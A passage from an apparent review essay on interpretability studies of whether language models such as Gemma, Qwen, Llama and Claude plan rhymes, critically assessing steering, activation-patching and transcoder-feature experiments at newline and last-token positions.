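The same thing happens outside poetry. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examines small transformers that process nested brackets, a task for which the experimenters could work out the correct mechanism exactly, as nobody can for a poem. Probes could read from the models how deeply the current bracket is nested, a distance within the nesting, and which open bracket has to be closed next. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking attention to the bracket that had to be closed next made it collapse.

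Knowing a probe's direction does not show which features drive the model's behaviour either. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) decomposed a probe that separates true from false statements and found that the features closest to its direction need not be the ones that drive behaviour.

A model can also use information at a position where a probe can barely read it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, changing the states at the objects' positions affected the answer, although probes could read the total from those states only weakly. In the final layer, probes could easily read the total there, but changing the states no longer affected the answer. So a weak probe result at a position in a poem doesn't prove that the position is unimportant.

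### Size and model family

As in the steering experiments, size alone doesn't explain which models use the newline. Gemma 3 27B uses it in these experiments, but Qwen3 32B, which is slightly larger, and Llama 3.1 70B, which is more than twice as large, do not. Even among Google's models, steering at the newline works in Gemma 2 9B, while newline patching fails completely in the larger Gemma 3 12B.

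Within the Gemma 3 family, size may still matter, since the effect goes from nothing at 12B to 67% at 27B. But one positive model out of 14 is too little evidence for Ma and Rui's conclusion that a newline site depends on a model's scale and architecture. Gemma 3 27B also differs from the others in its training text and how Google trained it, and any of these differences might be responsible. Instruction tuning is an unlikely cause, because Maar and colleagues could also steer the base version at the newline.

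The tokenizers also differ. The first lines in Ma and Rui's prompts end with a comma. Qwen and Llama models treat the comma and the newline as a single token, while Gemma models have one token for each. A separate newline token may make a rhyme easier to store there, but it isn't sufficient, because the smaller Gemma 3 models have it too. It probably isn't the whole explanation for Qwen and Llama either. The first lines that Maar and colleagues print have no comma at the end, so the newline should be its own token in all the models, yet steering at the newline had no pronounced effect in Qwen or Llama.

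The null results in Qwen and Llama don't rule out that the newline also carries the rhyme. After a newline patch, the second line can still attend to the original last word, so a model might keep the rhyme at both positions and use the one at the last word when the two differ. Patching the newline while blocking the second line's attention to the last word would test this. If the new rhyme then appeared, the newline would be a usable backup in these models, although not the position that normally decides the rhyme.

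These results make the claim about Claude more plausible in one way, because researchers found a newline site in at least one model from another company without using a transcoder. But most models that rhyme well appear to do so without a newline site.

### Whether the model normally reads the newline

A successful patch shows that Gemma 3 27B can take its rhyme from the newline, but Ma and Rui note that the newline might have this influence only when someone inserts a state there. They suggest further experiments on the five heads to test this.

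*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many intervention methods, including patching, often put a network into states unlike those it reaches on its own. An intervention can then produce the expected result through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier work in which patching part of a state succeeded through a parallel pathway that was otherwise dormant, although other researchers have disputed how common this is.

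Ma and Rui's patches are milder than multiplying a feature by −10, because Gemma itself produced each inserted state on a nearly identical prompt. Only the combination is unnatural, since the last word is "doom" but the newline has the state it would have if that word were "dread".

The attention-blocking experiment by Maar and colleagues makes a dormant pathway unlikely. Gemma 3 27B still rhymed when the second line couldn't attend to the last word of the first. The newline was then the only obvious place from which it could get the rhyme, and the state there was the model's own because the experiment inserted none.

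The weaker effect of last-word patching after layer 30 supports the same conclusion. If Gemma normally read the rhyme directly from the last word in later layers, as Qwen and Llama seem to do, patching that word in those layers should still have changed the rhyme.

### Five pairs and fixed openings

Five word pairs are a small sample of English rhymes. At the best layer, newline patching in Gemma 3 27B succeeded in 40% of lines for one pair and 90% for another, so different words could change the average considerably. Ma and Rui account for this in their layer-by-layer intervals by treating the pair as the unit rather than the line. For the results from patching all layers at once, they treat the 100 lines as independent, which makes the interval of 57 to 75% around the 67% too narrow. The contrast with Gemma 3 12B still holds, since none of its 100 lines changed rhyme, but a difference like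 that between 63% and 75% is too small to be reliable with this sample.

The prompts also limit what kind of planning the experiment can detect. Each prompt continues past the newline with the first three words of the second line, such as "when suddenly they" or "and hoped that", and these words are the same in both members of a pair. This makes the test of forward planning slightly stricter, because the rhyme has to persist through several words that the model didn't generate. But the experiment can't detect whether planning affects how the line begins, because the prompt supplies those words and Ma and Rui scored only how the line ends.

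Backward planning is therefore untested here. One example completion, "As though the sky had lost its rain", leads naturally to its rhyme, while another, "until they all became a toy", about laughing children, reads as if the model had found a rhyme for "joy" at the last moment. Both come from patches at the last word, and two lines are too few to settle the question. To test backward planning at the newline, researchers could end the prompts there, patch Gemma 3 27B, and apply Maar and colleagues' regeneration metric to the lines it writes. If the words before the ending made the new rhyme easier to recover without the first line, the newline's state would be shaping the rest of the line as well as its last word.

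## Small models and the failure to recover a plan at the newline

Jacopin stayed closer to Anthropic's method than the researchers who used averaged steering vectors or patching. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, a preprint from September 2026, he used cross-layer transcoder (CLT) features to repeat Anthropic's sweep, in which injecting "green" changed Claude's rhyme only at the newline position. He tested four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using six public CLTs. In two of the models, an injected feature could change the last word of a poem, but never when it was injected at the newline.

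### Choosing features by the words they promote

Lindsey and colleagues found Claude's "rabbit" and "habit" features by tracing a graph backwards from "rabbit" to features that were already active on the newline. Jacopin instead compared each feature's decoder direction with every token in the vocabulary and kept the features that most strongly promote ordinary English words. He then sorted these into rhyme groups with a pronouncing dictionary. For one Gemma 2 2B CLT, this left 287 of about 426,000 features.

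A feature chosen this way is good at making the model say a word, but the model may never use it to store a word for later. Jacopin acknowledges that his search favours features close to the output and could miss a plan in any other form. He chose this method because no software draws attribution graphs for these CLTs on consumer hardware. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues drew such graphs for Gemma 2 2B with a CLT of 2.5 million features, so larger hardware makes them possible for at least that model.

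His prompts also differ from the original ones. The small models rhyme only if the prompt already contains rhymes, so he used four-line poems that stop just before the last word. In one of them, the third line ends in "about" and the fourth breaks off after "And found a hidden passage". He set the features for words like "about" to a negative value, injected a feature for "around", and measured the probability that the model would write "around" next. He repeated this at every token of the prompt and at eight strengths.

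### One effective position

The table gives the best result for each of the seven combinations of model, CLT and rhyme.

| Model | Features in the CLT | Rhyme in the prompt | Best strength | Probability of the injected word before | Highest probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 426,000 | -out | 25 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 524,000 | -ee | 25 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.85 |
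| Qwen3-0.6B | 16,000 per layer | -ation | 25 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.009 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20,000 per layer | -teen | 1 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20,000 per layer | -teen | 5 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20,000 per layer | -ation | 10 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20,000 per layer | -ation | 2.5 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ |

In each of the seven combinations, injection had an effect at exactly one position. That position was the last token of the prompt in six combinations and the token before it in the seventh. Injecting at the newlines had no effect at any strength. The injected word became likely enough to change the text only in Gemma and Llama.

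Jacopin also reanalysed 444 earlier sweeps, which covered more poems and injected words in Gemma and Llama at one fixed strength. The intervention had a detectable effect in 247 of them, and that effect always peaked at the last token. So his result doesn't depend on just a few poems, although the injected word reached a probability of 0.1 in only 28 sweeps.

### Why steering works best at the last token

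Adding a vector that promotes "around" at the last token raises the score of "around" almost directly. If the vector is added at an earlier token, attention heads first have to carry its effect forward. A sweep across token positions with such a vector would therefore probably show the largest effect at the last token, even if the model kept a plan somewhere else.

A reviewer of an earlier version raised this objection, and Jacopin tested it on the three combinations with the largest effects. He replaced the injected feature with random features from the same layer and tracked the word each one promotes most. All ten random features in Gemma had their largest effect at the last token, as did nine of ten in Llama and six of ten in Qwen3-0.6B. The location of the peak is therefore generic and provides little evidence about rhyming.

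The chosen features raised the probability of their own words to as much as 0.48 in Gemma and 0.85 in Llama, while no random feature raised the probability of its own word above 0.003. In Qwen3-0.6B, the chosen feature did only about four times better than the best random one, so Jacopin doesn't count that case as a real redirection.

He thinks an effect this large is specific to rhyme features, but I think any feature that clearly promotes a single word may produce one. He selected his features for that property, and most random features lack it. A better control would inject a feature that promotes an unrelated word, such as "table", just as clearly. If "table" also reached 0.48, the size of the effect would have nothing to do with rhyme either.

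Jacopin's own earlier paper shows how misleading the last token can be. The first version of *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* reported the same peak in Gemma and Llama, called the last prompt token "the planning site" and presented the result as a replication of Anthropic's. He later added a correction, because Anthropic's site is the newline, which has no effect in these models. He had replicated the finding that only one position has an effect, but not where that position is.

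In Jacopin's sweep, steering the last word of the third line ("about" in the example) had no effect. But in *What's the plan?*, averaged steering vectors change the rhyme from that position in all 23 models, and in *Where's the Plan?*, swapping the state there moved most lines to the new rhyme in a 1B Llama model. The sweep therefore missed an effect that very probably exists, which is another reason to treat its null result at the newline as weak evidence.

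### Suppressing features that were not active

In Claude, the "rabbit" and "habit" features were active at the newline, so suppressing them interfered with something the model had represented. In all seven of Jacopin's combinations, the features he suppressed were inactive at the last prompt token. Setting an inactive feature to −25 only adds the reverse of its decoder direction, which pushes the model away from words like "about" while the injected feature pushes it towards "around". These tests therefore don't repeat the part of the original experiment that removed a planned word.

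The importance of the extra push varies a lot. In three Qwen3 combinations, Jacopin injected the new word without the push and got 96%, about 33% and about 7% of the full effect.

An error in the code for his earlier paper had hidden this problem. The code applied the CLT's encoder, which was trained on the state before the MLP layer, to the state after it. As a result, three rhyme features appeared active at the last token in Gemma. With the correct input, all three were exactly zero. The error didn't affect the steering results because they use only decoder directions.

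To look for a plan without choosing features in advance, Jacopin checked every feature active at the newlines, at some tokens in the middle of lines and at the last token. He counted a feature as plan-like if its decoder direction pointed towards the coming rhyme. In Gemma, 0.00% of active features at the newlines met this criterion, compared with 0.28% in the middle of lines. In Llama, the figures were 1.02% and 2.06%.

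In Jacopin's table, the rate at the newline is slightly higher than the rate in the middle of a line in three of the five Qwen3 combinations (0.76% against 0.69% in one of them), although he writes that it never is. With one poem per combination, differences this small probably mean nothing, and there is no sign of a concentration at the newline like the one in Claude's graph. But this check also selects features by the words they promote, so it would miss a feature that represents a planned word without promoting it directly.

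### Letting the model write the whole line

Because a model that supplies only the last word of a poem has little left to plan, Jacopin ran a second experiment in which the prompt stopped at the newline after the third line and the model wrote the whole fourth line. He sampled 8,640 lines from four combinations of model and CLT, in equal numbers with no steering, suppression only, injection only, and both. He applied the steering at that newline.

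Steering strongly affected the first word of the next line. With both interventions in Gemma, "around" came first in 703 of 720 lines, compared with none of 720 without steering. In Llama, the injected word "that" came first in 470 of 540 lines, compared with one without steering. A typical steered line from Gemma is "Around the town, she went about", which starts with the injected word and still rhymes with the "about" of the line before.

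The newline was now the last token of the prompt, so this is the same last-token effect as in the first sweep. Claude, by contrast, usually placed an injected word at the end of the line. The two experiments may differ as much in the kind of feature injected as in the kind of model, since Jacopin chose his features for their effect on the output.

Whether steering changed the rhyme depends a little on whether one counts lines ending in "around". In Gemma, 38 of 720 steered lines ended in a word like "around" or "found", against 21 of 720 unsteered lines. But the steered lines that ended in "around" may just repeat the injected word. Without lines ending in "around", the counts are 23 and 17, a difference that chance easily explains.

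Jacopin goes further and counts only lines that don't contain "around". On that basis, 0 lines end in the new rhyme with steering and 17 without, and he concludes from his stricter counts that steering removes rhymes the model would have found on its own. This doesn't follow, because 703 of the 720 steered lines contain "around", which leaves only 17 that could count. At the unsteered rate, we would expect fewer than one of those to end in the new rhyme. The fairest reading is that steering at the newline made no measurable difference to the rhyme.

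The experiment would have detected a switch to the injected rhyme in as few as 1.3% to 6.1% of lines, depending on the combination. By comparison, injecting a planned word in Claude worked for 70% of lines. Jacopin set his criteria before running the experiment but added the recounts afterwards.

However, most of the injected features had little chance of affecting the end of the line. According to Jacopin's list of features, the one for "around" has only three attention layers after it, and Llama's feature for "that" has only one. For the largest Gemma CLT, the injected feature is in the last layer. No attention follows that layer, so a vector at the newline can affect the rest of the line only through the next word the model writes. In that case, the injected half of the intervention was guaranteed to produce a null result. In Gemma 3 27B, by comparison, the rhyme moves to the newline about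 halfway through the network.

Jacopin replies that at least some features act earlier. He tested one from Gemma's layer 16, which is followed by nine attention layers, and its effect was also concentrated at the last token. But it raised the injected word's probability to only 0.0004, so this isn't a very sensitive test of the newline.

### Replacing the newline's state in Gemma 2 2B

Activation patching avoids these problems, because the replacement state can carry a plan in any form. Jacopin wrote pairs of poems whose first three lines differ only in the last word of the third line, which sets a different rhyme. He replaced the state at the newline after that word in one poem with the state from the same place in the other, then let Gemma write the fourth line.

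When he replaced the state at all layers at once, 11 of 1,260 lines (less than 1%) switched to the other poem's rhyme, compared with 4 of 1,260 without patching. The difference could be chance. When he replaced one layer at a time, 10 lines switched. Gemma kept the original rhyme in roughly 30% of lines with or without the patch, which is about as often as it rhymes at all on these prompts.

The inserted states did differ from the ones they replaced, with a cosine similarity as low as 0.925. They also had a small effect on the text. With patching, 33 lines began with the last word of the other poem's third line, compared with 4 without it. So the newline carries some information about the preceding word, but Gemma doesn't appear to use that information for the rhyme.

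In Jacopin's controls, replacing a state with itself changed nothing, as it should. Patching in the state from a poem whose third line ends in a rhyming word left Gemma's rhyming rate statistically unchanged, so patching itself doesn't seem to disturb the rhyme.

He doesn't report patching the last word of the third line, which would have been the more useful control. If that had moved many lines to the other rhyme, it would have shown that patching can redirect a rhyme in Gemma 2 2B and that the newline is the wrong place to do it. *Where's the Plan?* makes that result likely, since last-word patching often worked in Gemma 3 1B. But it almost never worked in Qwen3 0.6B, so one can't assume that it works in every small model.

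Still, this is the preprint's best evidence that Gemma 2 2B has no newline site, because it doesn't depend on which features Jacopin chose. It covers only that model. He left out Llama 3.2 1B, which rhymed at most 8% of lines in poems of this form, too few for this kind of test.

### How much the settings matter

The size of the effect at the last token depends heavily on choices unrelated to planning, such as the strength, whose best value ranged from 1 to 25. In one Qwen3-0.6B combination, the effect weakened steadily as the strength increased, so a researcher who used 25 everywhere would have missed most of it.

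The choice of feature mattered even more. In Qwen3-0.6B with the smaller CLT, the feature that best represented the whole rhyme group raised the target word's probability by a factor of 3.5, while the feature closest to the particular word, "myself", raised it by a factor of 33,860. For the "-teen" prompts, however, the group feature was about three times as effective as the word feature. A test that uses a single hand-picked feature can therefore make the same model look easy or almost impossible to steer. The original sweep in Claude also used one injected feature.

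Large ratios can be misleading too. The 33,860-fold rise left "myself" with a probability of only 0.009 because its starting probability was so low. Jacopin sensibly recommends reporting the probability before and after, along with what the model writes.

He also argues that the size of the effect depends on the transcoder, not the model. His data can't really separate the two, because the CLTs with large effects all belong to Gemma and Llama, and those with small effects all belong to Qwen3. He used two different CLTs with the same rhyme only in Qwen3-0.6B, and there the choice of feature explains much of the gap.

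For the same reason, his comparison of the two Qwen3 sizes is weak evidence about planning. The effect was larger in the 0.6B model than in the 1.7B model for both rhymes, but all four effects were far too small to change the text.

### A search from the output backwards

A weakness of Jacopin's search is that it starts from features that promote a word, whether or not the model used them. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, started from the model's output, as Anthropic did. They gave the carrot line to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, which continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit."

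Their features came from sparse autoencoders trained on the outputs of the MLP layers. In their method, a feature is evidence of planning for a later word if it passes two tests:

1. Its decoder direction promotes that word.
2. Subtracting the direction at an earlier token changes the next token, changes at least one of the words in between and removes the later word from the text.

No group of features passed both tests at any point in the line. Nainani and colleagues also inspected the circuit behind "habit", which contains about 26,000 features that together recover at least 60% of the model's prediction. Some respond to sounds such as "et", and others to expressions of compulsion such as "had to grab" and "must". Features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the last token before the word. The researchers therefore suggest that Gemma improvised, combining sound and meaning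 at the end of the line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find this mechanism in Claude.

The finding complements Jacopin's because it comes from features that took part in the prediction. But it concerns one poem, and the researchers applied autoencoders trained on the base model to the tuned one. Their first test also requires a particular word, so a model that prepared only for a sound would fail it. The sound features in the circuit might be that kind of preparation.

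The same method did find signs of planning in some of Gemma's code. Of 60 short programming tasks that the model had solved, the method classed 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and left the rest undecided. In one task, Gemma had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which requires the index "1" near the end of the command. When a feature that promotes "1" was subtracted earlier in the command, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed.

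If the code result is planning, the method can detect planning in this model, which makes the negative result for the poem more informative. I'm not convinced that it is, though. Changing the next token often changes the rest of a program, so many kinds of disruption could pass the second test. The earliest feature in the sorting example is also in the first layer, on the word "sorted", where the model has had very little chance to form a plan. Subtracting random features of similar strength would show how often disruption alone passes the test.

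### Model size, an invisible plan or improvisation

Jacopin considers three explanations for his results, one of which is model size. By his estimate, Claude 3.5 Haiku is a hundred to a thousand times larger than the models he tested, and Hanna and Ameisen found that planning in Qwen-3 increases with size. Steering Gemma 2 9B at the newline worked in *What's the plan?*, which fits this explanation, but size can't be the whole explanation, since much larger Qwen3 and Llama models have no newline site.

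Alternatively, the small models may store a plan in a form that Jacopin's features don't capture. His sweeps can't exclude this, because they missed even the last word of the third line. The patching experiment makes it much less likely for Gemma 2 2B, at least for a plan stored at the newline. For the Llama and Qwen3 models he tested, the evidence against a newline plan comes mainly from *Where's the Plan?*, where newline patching had little or no effect in models of the same sizes.

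The remaining explanation is improvisation. An earlier version of the preprint stated this as a finding, but after reviewers objected, Jacopin weakened it to an inference from the lack of evidence for a plan. I think these models most likely do improvise the *word*, and the result from Nainani and colleagues also suggests this.

The *sound* is probably available earlier. Steering and patching at the last word change the rhyme in several models of about this size, so these models probably get the sound from the end of the previous line, as the larger Qwen-3 models do. This could still count as forward planning for a sound, though not for a word.

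Gemma 2 would be a good family for finding the model size at which this changes. Researchers could patch the newline and the last word in the 2B and 9B models, using the same poems. If only the 9B model switched rhymes after newline patching, they could trace graphs backwards from its rhyming words to see whether features for particular words, such as "rabbit", are active at the newline.
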